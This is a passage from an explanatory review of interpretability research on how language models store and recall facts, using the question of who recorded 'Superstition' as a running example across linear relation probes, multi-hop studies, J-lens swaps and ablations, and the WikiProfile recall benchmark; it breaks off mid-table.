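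They tested 47 relations in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same first token as the full model for subjects it was not fitted on. Causality is whether an experimenter can run the formula backwards to change the answer. GPT-J says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. With o and o′ as the final vectors for the two musicians, the change

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

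should make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. Running it backwards usually succeeded even more often.

The approximation failed for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method agreed with the model on more than 6% of them. The approximation did worst where the answers were names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for a single layer to encode linearly. Recording artists are also a large set of names, so one matrix for "recorded by" would probably do poorly. Songs do have one advantage over companies, since many titles share an artist.

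Where the formula works, it can uncover facts that are missing from a model's output. The researchers wrote "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts of this type, the model ranked the true answer first in 2%, while the formula, applied to the subject's vector, ranked it first in 54%. Misleading text can therefore change the model's answer while the subject's vector still contains the correct information.

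More recent work suggests that success depends less on the relation than on the subject's vector. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a more modern model. Agreement was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then built a variant of the J-lens that reads a subject's vector in the neutral context "... is known for", without being given the relation. The linear formula mostly worked when the answer was among the things the name brings up anyway. Across 28 relations, it tended to work better the higher this lens ranked the model's answer, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

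In their data, the relation most like song and artist is probably product and company. When OLMo wrote freely about 522 products, it mentioned the right company for 22% of them, and the company was among the lens's top five tokens for 19%. For cities and their countries, the figures were 96% and 71%. If songs are like products, a typical song might not bring up its artist very strongly, although a hit like "Superstition" could be an exception.

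Rohweder and colleagues also describe two problems that would affect songs. The first token of an answer can be uninformative, as it is for the many universities whose names begin with "University" and would be for bands whose names begin with "The". The model also confused obscure actors with other entities that had the same last name, and it could similarly confuse a little-known song called "Thriller" with the much more famous one.

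### Revisions of the account

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggested that MLPs add the facts and attention selects among them. Newer work casts doubt on both claims.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families of models by intervening on their attention and MLP parts. In GPT-type models, the early MLPs again played a key role in storing facts. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the facts were concentrated more in attention. The layers Meng and colleagues identified may therefore not be where another model stores the artist of "Superstition".

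Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, question the idea that the MLP works as a lookup table. They study a one-layer transformer that has to memorise N subjects with R facts each. They prove that it can do this with vectors of length

d = 6R log N + 1

which is short even for a very large number of subjects. Each subject's vector is then a sum of codes, one for each of its facts, and the MLP only selects the code that fits the relation. For a song, the vector would contain separate codes for the artist, the album and the year, and "recorded by" would make the MLP pass on the artist's code. The facts still take up about as many parameters in total, but these are in the subjects' vectors and no longer in the MLP.

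Models that the researchers trained on artificial facts developed this structure. In the most direct test, they froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded entirely different facts. The MLP picked out the right answers without further training. It had therefore learned a general way to select facts rather than a lookup table, which would have kept returning the old answers.

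Unlike these subjects, real songs have titles of several tokens, so a language model has to build the vector for "Superstition" across its layers. Rohweder and colleagues point out that this leaves room for both mechanisms. MLPs in the early and middle layers could look up the song's attributes and add them to the vector, and later parts could select the one that matches the relation. This fits well with the order of events that Geva and colleagues found, from title to relation to artist. It is still uncertain which parts of the network store the pair of title and artist, and this probably differs between models.

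### The mother of the singer of "Superstition"

A prompt can also depend on who the singer is without asking for his name. Yang and colleagues studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity and the answer is his mother, Lula. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 such prompts of 52 types, and looked separately for the two steps, or hops, from the song to the singer and from the singer to his mother.

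For the hop to the singer, they took the vector x at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" in a given layer and computed

EntRec = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U)["Stevie"]

W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores at the end of the network, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that normally comes before it. The result is the log probability of "Stevie" if the model had to produce a token from that layer. Yang and colleagues then changed the prompt so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, either by replacing the song, for instance with "Thriller", or by replacing the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted the hop as successful if "Stevie" scored higher with the original prompt. Chance would give a success rate of 50%.

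For the hop to the mother, they compared the model's predictions p₂ after the full prompt with its predictions p₁ after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

Consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is smaller when two distributions agree. They then nudged x in the direction that raises the score of "Stevie" fastest and checked whether consistency rose as well. If it did, a stronger representation of the singer had made the model treat the question more like a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. Chance is again 50%. Comparing whole distributions has the advantage that the test still works if the model doesn't know the mother's name.

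The table gives the rates in the layer where each was highest.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stevie" scores higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| "Stevie" scores higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising "Stevie" raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at reaching the bridge entity but no better at using it. When the song, or its equivalent, changed, both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of cases in the 7B model. When the relation changed, both succeeded in 38% of cases in the 7B model and 43% in the 70B model. Chance is 25% for either kind of change.

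These averages hide large differences between types of question. For prompts that ask for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the hop to the country succeeded in 97%, 92% and 100% of cases in the three models when the anthem changed. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 types exceeded 80% on this test of the first hop, but only 5 did on the second hop, from the bridge entity to the answer. For both hops together, 12 types passed the researchers' threshold of 64% (80% of 80%). The bridge entity reliably influenced the answer in all three models for only a few types, including questions about the founder of the university where somebody studied.

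"Stevie" becoming more likely when the prompt asks for his mother shows that a model can retrieve a singer's name without writing it or having to give it as the answer. This nearly tests whether a name becomes active when nobody asks for it, but the prompt mentions "the singer", and the model needs to identify him to find his mother. Replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist" made the name less likely in most cases, so the title isn't solely responsible.

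The measure also counts any increase, so "Stevie" could go from extremely unlikely to very unlikely and still count as a success. Even when the name becomes more active, the model might not use it to reach the final answer, because it could know the mother of the singer of "Superstition" in another way. Nudging the vector tests whether the name can affect the answer, but later experiments in J-space test this more directly by exchanging one singer for another inside the model.

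### Shortcuts and training

One such route is a direct association. Biographies of Stevie Wonder often mention both "Superstition" and Lula, and a model trained on many of them could connect the two without first identifying the singer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed shortcuts. They built a new dataset, SOCRATES, from chains of facts whose first and last entities never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing a common name. They would probably have excluded the prompt about Stevie Wonder's mother.

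The researchers tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. For each model, they counted only questions where it could recall both individual facts, and they excluded answers that stated the bridge entity first. When the bridge entity was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly. When it was a year, as in naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born, they answered only 5% to 6% correctly. The country result is based on 166 questions and the year result on 6,975, because the filter removed far more of the country questions.

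Models can therefore combine two facts without writing out the steps or using shortcuts, but their success depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity. None of the questions used a singer as the bridge entity, so the success rate for singers could be anywhere between these extremes. Larger models were only slightly better at combining facts internally. Models did much better when they could write out the steps, and their success rates then differed less between countries and years.

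Training may explain part of this. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, connected by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data included every individual fact and a sample of questions that combined facts. They tested the models on new combinations.

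After training on 20,000 two-step questions, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-step questions, it answered 2.5% correctly, and it needed ten times as many to reach 94.6%. Four-step questions took a hundred times as many. The main reason was that the number of possible combinations of relations grows from 400 for two steps to 160,000 for four. When the researchers fixed the relations in the first two of the four steps, 20,000 questions were enough.

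They also probed the model that had learned the four-step questions and found the bridge entities in successively deeper layers. They used activation patching to test whether the answer depended on these entities. A model of this kind needs more layers for every additional step. Starting with short questions and moving on to longer ones reduced the training needed, but longer questions still required much more.

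A language model may therefore know who sings "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother is but lack practice in combining such facts. Ordinary text often states single facts but contains relatively few phrases like "the mother of the singer of". The comparison is loose because Yao and colleagues' models were tiny and learned only these invented facts, whereas a large language model may learn the skill from other kinds of text.

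Ravfogel and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model needs more capacity to answer a multi-step question if it doesn't write down the steps. In their constructions, a transformer that answers k-step questions directly needs either an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts, or vectors whose length grows roughly as Rᵏ, so that each subject's vector can hold every chain of facts that starts from it. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, the required vector length grows only as R log N + k. Asking for the singer of "Superstition" takes one step (k = 1), so a single selection from the title's vector is enough.

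## Does naming an artist depend on the representations a model reasons with?

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" in one forward pass, a model has to represent Stevie Wonder as an intermediate step, unless it has learned a shortcut. "Who recorded 'Superstition'?" asks only for his name, so the model might answer it without the representations it uses for reasoning. An experimenter can test this by finding those representations, changing or removing them, and checking whether the model still gives the right name. The most developed tool for this is the J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

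### How the J-lens works

The J-lens turns a vector from the middle of the network into a ranked list of tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones. These effects form a Jacobian, the kind of table that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations such as the instrument a musician plays. The lens uses the average

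Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], with t′ ≥ t

which runs over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In any single text, the effect of a change depends partly on what that text is about. Averaging should leave the effects that an activation has across many contexts. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by Jₗ and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

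Without Jₗ, this is the logit lens, which Yang and colleagues used to look for the bridge entity. The two lenses agree in the last layers, but the J-lens finds intermediate concepts in earlier layers, where the logit lens gives mostly noise. For a question about "Superstition", the J-lens might list "funk", "Motown" and "Stevie", even if the model writes none of these words.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activation. But the J-space contains only weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. On ordinary text, the J-space component accounts for at most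 10% of the variance.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many the model has. The lists are largely uninterpretable before about layer 38 and mostly show the next token after about layer 92, so the experiments concentrate on the layers in between.

To swap two concepts, the researchers place their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

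h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and c contains two numbers that measure how strongly each concept is present. Applying σ swaps these numbers, so if "Stevie" was strong and "Michael" weak, the reverse is now true. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

To ablate the J-space, the researchers find the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position in a band of layers and remove the activation's component along each of them. They leave in place the vector for any token among the intact model's ten most likely predictions, because removing it might delete the word the model was about to write.

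### Exchanging the concept in the middle

When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every position changes its top answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The new concept's answer became the top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is stronger evidence than Yang and colleagues' nudging experiment, because the model has to produce the particular answer that belongs to the new concept.

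The vector for "ant" might already contain some of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly and the model wouldn't have to work it out from "ant". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model apparently uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

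These trials show that J-lens vectors matter, but any other representation of the same concept might work equally well. To check, the researchers represented each concept without the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied, say, China through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a J-space component, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer in 90 two-step prompts.

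| What the researchers swapped | New concept's answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the forward pass. This stopped later layers from using the altered remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder had acted mainly through the J-space.

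In an appendix example close to a question about songs, the researchers asked the model the nationality of the man who wrote *The Nutcracker* and *Swan Lake*, and it said "Russian". When they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in its activations, it said "German", and the reverse swap also worked. The model can therefore use a composer's name as an intermediate concept without writing it down. But it needed the name here to answer a further question, so the experiment doesn't show that simply naming the composer would depend on the same representation.

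Other swaps come closer to a one-step question. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is", and replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across four countries and four kinds of question, these swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps succeeded less often with months, rarely with animals, and in none of 48 trials with number words, unless the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

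"The capital of France is" and "'Superstition' was recorded by" both name a subject and can be completed with one stored fact. If recall works the same way for songs as for countries, replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" in the J-space should change the answer from Stevie Wonder to Michael Jackson. That change would show that the J-space can influence recall of a single fact, but not that recall needs it, because the model might also find the artist through another route that the swap overrides.

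### Processes that ignore the swap

The J-space doesn't influence everything a model does with a piece of information. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never mentioned. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

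The J-lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. So a concept can be in the J-space without the model using it for the task, just as a probe can find information that later layers don't use. Similarly, if the J-lens listed "Stevie" before a model answered "Stevie Wonder", that wouldn't show how the model got the name.

Sometimes information appears in the J-space only if the task calls for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it must track the character count to know where to break each line. In one passage, the J-lens listed no numbers during this task, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages.

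These experiments suggest that the wording of a prompt could affect whether naming a song's artist depends on the J-space. "Who recorded 'Superstition'?" asks the model to report a fact and might depend on it, whereas "'Superstition' is a song by" could be the middle of an ordinary music article and might not. Anyone testing recall should therefore use both wordings.

Arithmetic shows how automatic and deliberate steps can combine. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the J-lens lists 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space for another number has almost no effect on the answer. The sum seems to reach the J-space already computed, much like the sums that Logan's practised child simply knows. But replacing 21 with 63 there makes the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later steps therefore use the sum in the J-space, even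 though it was computed elsewhere. An artist's name could similarly come from an automatic lookup and still have to be in the J-space before the model can use it for anything else.

### Does recall survive without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues found that one-step factual recall doesn't depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space. If this is right, a model with its J-space ablated should still name the singer of "Superstition".

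However, the ablation results don't clearly support this. The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with ablations over three ranges of layers. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The model also still did well at finding the odd one out, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and answering questions from a supplied passage (SQuAD). But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answers itself, it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. It also scored below Haiku on two-step questions, analogies, a simple cipher, translation, summaries and sonnets.

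A question about who recorded a song resembles TriviaQA more than MMLU. None of the tasks where performance held up required the model to produce a fact that was missing from the text it was given. The drop on TriviaQA could have several causes, which have different implications for songs.

**Recognising a name may be easier than producing it.** In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank "Stevie Wonder" above three other names. A weak association with the title could be enough for that, but not enough to produce his name without options. The other tasks partly fit this explanation. The model could still find the odd one out, which involves choosing from a list, but its score fell on completing analogies, which requires supplying a new word.

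After the ablation, the model could still extract answers to SQuAD questions, which are often names, so the ablation doesn't simply stop it from writing names. It seems to make it harder for the model to find an answer that isn't in the text. In an experiment in the appendix, the researchers used 63 sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the same vector in layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both cases.

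A model can therefore sometimes produce a name that isn't in the early part of the J-space, although the name has to be there later, close to the output. This gives some support to the claim that recall is automatic. But the researchers removed only one vector here, compared with ten at every position in the TriviaQA test, and they included only sentences for which the intact model gave the name a probability of at least 85%.

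Another experiment suggests that the J-space is important for producing a word. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space component of the item's representation for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation had this effect in 5% of trials. But the model could choose any sport, while naming the singer of a particular song requires recalling a specific fact, so this result may not carry over.

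**Trivia questions may require inference first.** They often describe the answer indirectly. A question about the Motown singer who had a 1972 hit with a famous clavinet riff requires the model to combine several clues before it can name Stevie Wonder. The ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, so it would probably lower accuracy on these questions too. The ablation also affected some context-dependent predictions in ordinary text. In one case, the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist who had named a plant species. Without the J-space, the model still wrote something plausible, but it no longer reflected the botanist's nationality.

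If this explains the whole drop, then a question that needs only one fact, such as "Who recorded 'Superstition'?", might be unaffected. The researchers don't report separate TriviaQA scores for questions that need one fact and questions that combine several, so we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

The ablation may damage more than reasoning. In separate experiments on descriptions of experience, removing more vectors or later layers tended to make the model's answers incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before the ablation had any other visible effect. But the ablation doesn't cause general confusion, since it changed the model's predictions far less at most positions in ordinary text than on two-step questions.

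A more specific problem is that the ablation may delete part of the answer. The vector at the title may already contain some information about the artist, which attention heads later move to the end of the question. The ablation spares tokens that the model is about to write, and the researchers' description suggests that they chose these tokens separately for each position. If so, and if "Stevie" is among the ten most active J-lens vectors at the title, the ablation will remove it there unless the model is about to write "Stevie" at that point, which is unlikely. The model might then fail even if it didn't need any other concept to find the artist.

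Of these explanations, only the need for inference would mean that simple recall is completely independent of the J-space. Under the others, either recall does depend on it or this ablation is too blunt to tell. The claim about one-step recall is therefore less well supported than the claims about continuing a passage or breaking lines, where a targeted swap had no effect.

An experimenter could settle much of this using songs that the intact model always attributes correctly. She would ask for each artist with a plain question, an unfinished sentence and a multiple-choice question, and exclude all tokens of the artist's name from the removal at every position. As a control, she would remove random directions of the same size. If the model still answered the plain questions, the retrieval would pass the stricter test of automaticity. If it failed only on the plain questions and unfinished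 sentences, recognition and production would differ even for simple facts.

### What the lens can miss

The basic J-lens covers only single-token concepts, so it can't represent most artists' names and titles in full. It might list "Stevie" for Stevie Wonder, but only a meaningless fragment for a singer with a rarer name. The Tchaikovsky swap failed when Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens vectors for the first token of each composer's name.

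They made it work with a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that break off just before the word, and averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. The vector for a word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, Σ describes how the activations normally vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In tests with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths.

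To use the template lens for songs, an experimenter would have to choose the artists and albums in advance and run a few hundred forward passes for each. The lens also sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concepts. This is a particular problem for recall because the template for "Stevie Wonder" would come from passages in which his name is about to appear, so it might mostly reflect that the model is ready to write it.

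The J-lens may also miss an artist lookup that happens early in the network. Geva and colleagues found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about a subject, but the J-lens gives little readable output in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens fails to read what is there. An ablation that starts at layer 38 would also come too late to block a lookup in those layers.

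Several artists appearing together in the model's J-space would be hard to interpret too. After the model read the single word "shark", related words such as "whale" and "ocean" appeared there. When it read a long list of words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words it hadn't read yet. Finding "Stevie", "Marvin" and "Smokey" together might therefore just mean that the model is representing Motown singers in general, not comparing three candidates.

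Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, ask which directions the averaging favours in the first place. An average can differ a lot from the individual Jacobians that go into it, and they show this for four open language models. They then break down the effect of a direction v into three factors. The direction that the average Jacobian amplifies most has the strength

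σ₁ = max ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a change along v has on the final layer. The factor ρ_τ is close to 1 if the effect stays the same at successive later positions, and ρ_c is close to 1 if it is the same in different texts. The J-lens therefore gives more weight to directions with large, lasting and consistent effects, such as those representing a document's topic, than to directions whose effects change quickly from one word to the next.

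Every token has a J-lens vector, but each vector is a mixture in which the favoured directions have more weight. The vector for "Stevie" might capture a representation of the singer that influences the whole conversation but miss one that the model uses only when it answers. Recall that doesn't go through the J-space may therefore involve representations that are merely short-lived, and these could still include intermediate steps.

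Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain any amount of the variance in the activations. The J-space's small share of the variance is therefore no evidence that it is either unimportant or special. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial prediction task and a small transformer trained on it, but not on factual questions.

Anthropic has released the code and a demonstration on open models, so outside researchers can try these methods, but they can't repeat the TriviaQA test on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are private. Rohweder and colleagues have already used a variant of the lens on OLMo-3-7B. They wanted to predict when a linear formula can decode a fact, which is a different question from whether recall in an open model survives the removal of its J-space.

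### The comparison with people

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run side by side without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it becomes available to all of them at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory, find the parallels with the J-space striking. They particularly value the swaps, which they describe as something neuroscientists can only dream of, and the finding that routine tasks carry on regardless. Their commentary isn't fully independent, since Anthropic invited it and they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing.

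Dehaene and Naccache also have doubts. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and more or less completely, which they call ignition, and at first they saw no proof of this in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues responded by adding an experiment in which they blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about layer 38 the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. The experiment doesn't tell us whether the model would settle on one singer for a song like "Hallelujah", which could bring to mind both Leonard Cohen and Jeff Buckley, because there the title is clear and only the answer is ambiguous.

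Another doubt is that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Later analyses narrowed the gap, finding that when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present across all the layers examined, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also stress that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a forward pass doesn't have. Writing text and reading it back gives the model a kind of loop, so human recall may be a better comparison for deliberate retrieval with written steps than for a direct answer.

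### Other ways to separate recall from reasoning

Other researchers have looked for network components or weights that matter more for recall than for reasoning, or the reverse. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models through Layer-wise Attention and Activation Analysis* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models artificial language puzzles and used activation patching and ablation to identify the layers and attention heads that mattered for each ability. Switching off the recall components reduced accuracy at retrieving facts by up to 15% and left reasoning intact. Switching off the reasoning components had a similar effect in the other direction. The separation is modest, because the models could still retrieve most of the facts. Artificial puzzles also lack the many articles and playlists that connect a real song to its singer.

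Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found directions in the residual stream that distinguish reasoning tasks from tasks that rely on memory (*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Moving the activations along such a direction changed how well the models reasoned. But reasoning problems and memory questions usually also differ in subject and wording, and the direction may partly reflect those differences. It also doesn't show how a model found a particular name, only how it approaches a type of question.

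*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to identify and suppress the parts of a model's weights most associated with memorisation. Curvature measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change slightly, and memorised texts leave a different pattern of curvature from skills that many texts draw on. After the suppression, the models were worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without documents, but they could still reason logically and find facts in a supplied text. The decline in arithmetic alongside recall fits the observation that Sonnet 4.5 seems to compute the sum of 4 and 17 outside the J-space.

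None of these three studies focused on title-artist pairs. But the weight-editing results and the TriviaQA scores together show that models get worse at recalling facts without documents when researchers either suppress memorised material or remove the J-space. We would expect this if a name comes from a stored association but the model needs the J-space to turn it into an answer. The experiments used different models and questions, so this explanation remains a guess until someone tries both interventions on the same songs.

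## Which names come out directly, and which are stored but not reached?

A model that names the wrong artist for a song may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored the title-artist pair and failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but a model that never stored the artist needs more training data, more parameters or a document to consult, while one that did may only need a better way to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to tell the two cases apart, and tested 13 models on it.

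### Testing storage and recall separately

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two items that occur in the same passage. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The two storage tests use a passage from this article. In one, the passage stops just before Paterson's name, and in the other, it ends with a question about the name.

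Four other questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday wording. The other two ask for the band that Bobby Paterson formed with them. Each of these four also has a multiple-choice version, which makes ten questions per fact. The researchers collected eight answers to every question with thinking off and eight with it on, about 4.5 million in total, and had another language model grade them. The grade of a question q is

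g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count.

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks, with thinking off. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions without the passage. A model that reliably names a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist doesn't know the fact in this sense.

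Combining the two tests gives five profiles. Calderon and colleagues use the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The table shows what each profile means for this fact, and what share of all facts has that profile in Google's Gemini-3-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemma3-27B, a smaller Google model with public weights.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
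|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage with "the Boardwalk" and doesn't know the fact, even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
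| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but answers all four questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage, but with thinking works out the answers, for instance from what it has stored about Manchester's clubs | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

According to the paper's results section, frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of facts, but fail to recall 26–34% of the facts directly and 11–12% even with thinking. The introduction gives 25–33% instead of 26–34%. Among models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall without it, although none of the facts should require reasoning.

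Larger models mainly store more facts. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. A small model that names the wrong artist for a song has probably not stored the right one, but a frontier model that makes the same mistake is more likely to have stored it if the song is well known enough to have a Wikipedia article.

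The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the researchers repeated the analysis with five other values. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when a fact counted as encoded only if the model completed the passage correctly more than 99% of the time. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors when the cut-off was stricter.

### Could the model be guessing from the passage?

The conclusion that frontier models store nearly everything depends on the passage tasks, where the passages contain clues to the answer. Half of the passages are longer than 100 words. Suppose one describes a funk song from 1972 with a clavinet riff, released by Motown as the lead single from *Talking Book*, and breaks off just before the singer's name. A model could complete it with "Stevie Wonder" even if it had never linked him to the title "Superstition". Turning thinking off doesn't prevent this,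 because a model can also combine clues within a forward pass.

Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that models couldn't guess. A language model proposed names that the passage did not give away, and further checks rejected almost two thirds of the proposals. "Bobby Paterson" is hard to guess because nothing about a Glasgow band suggests that name. The Boardwalk is easier to guess for a model that has stored a few facts about Manchester's music scene. The smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply contain the answers. However, a larger model has more background knowledge to guess with, so comparing small and large models can't separate better guessing from better storage.

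A more direct check would use passages about facts that cannot be in the training data, such as the line-ups of bands that formed after the training cutoff. If a model completed 20% of those passages correctly, a similar share of the facts it appears to store might be guesses. The experiment doesn't include this control, so we should treat 95–98% as an upper estimate.

For 72% of the facts, however, Gemini-3-Pro answered all four questions without any passage, so guessing from the passage can't explain those answers. Guessing could only affect the 26% of facts counted as encoded but not recalled directly. If the model guessed some of these, it has more encoding failures and fewer recall failures than the table suggests.

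Even if the model isn't guessing, a pair it can retrieve only after reading 100 related words is stored in a weaker sense than one it can retrieve from the title. This difference matters less for deciding how to improve the model, because the right cue would still help.

### Hits and B-sides

Language models have long done worse on rare facts. Earlier researchers mostly thought this was because the models lacked the capacity to memorise everything they saw only a few times. Calderon and colleagues tested whether this still holds by comparing facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro.

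| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
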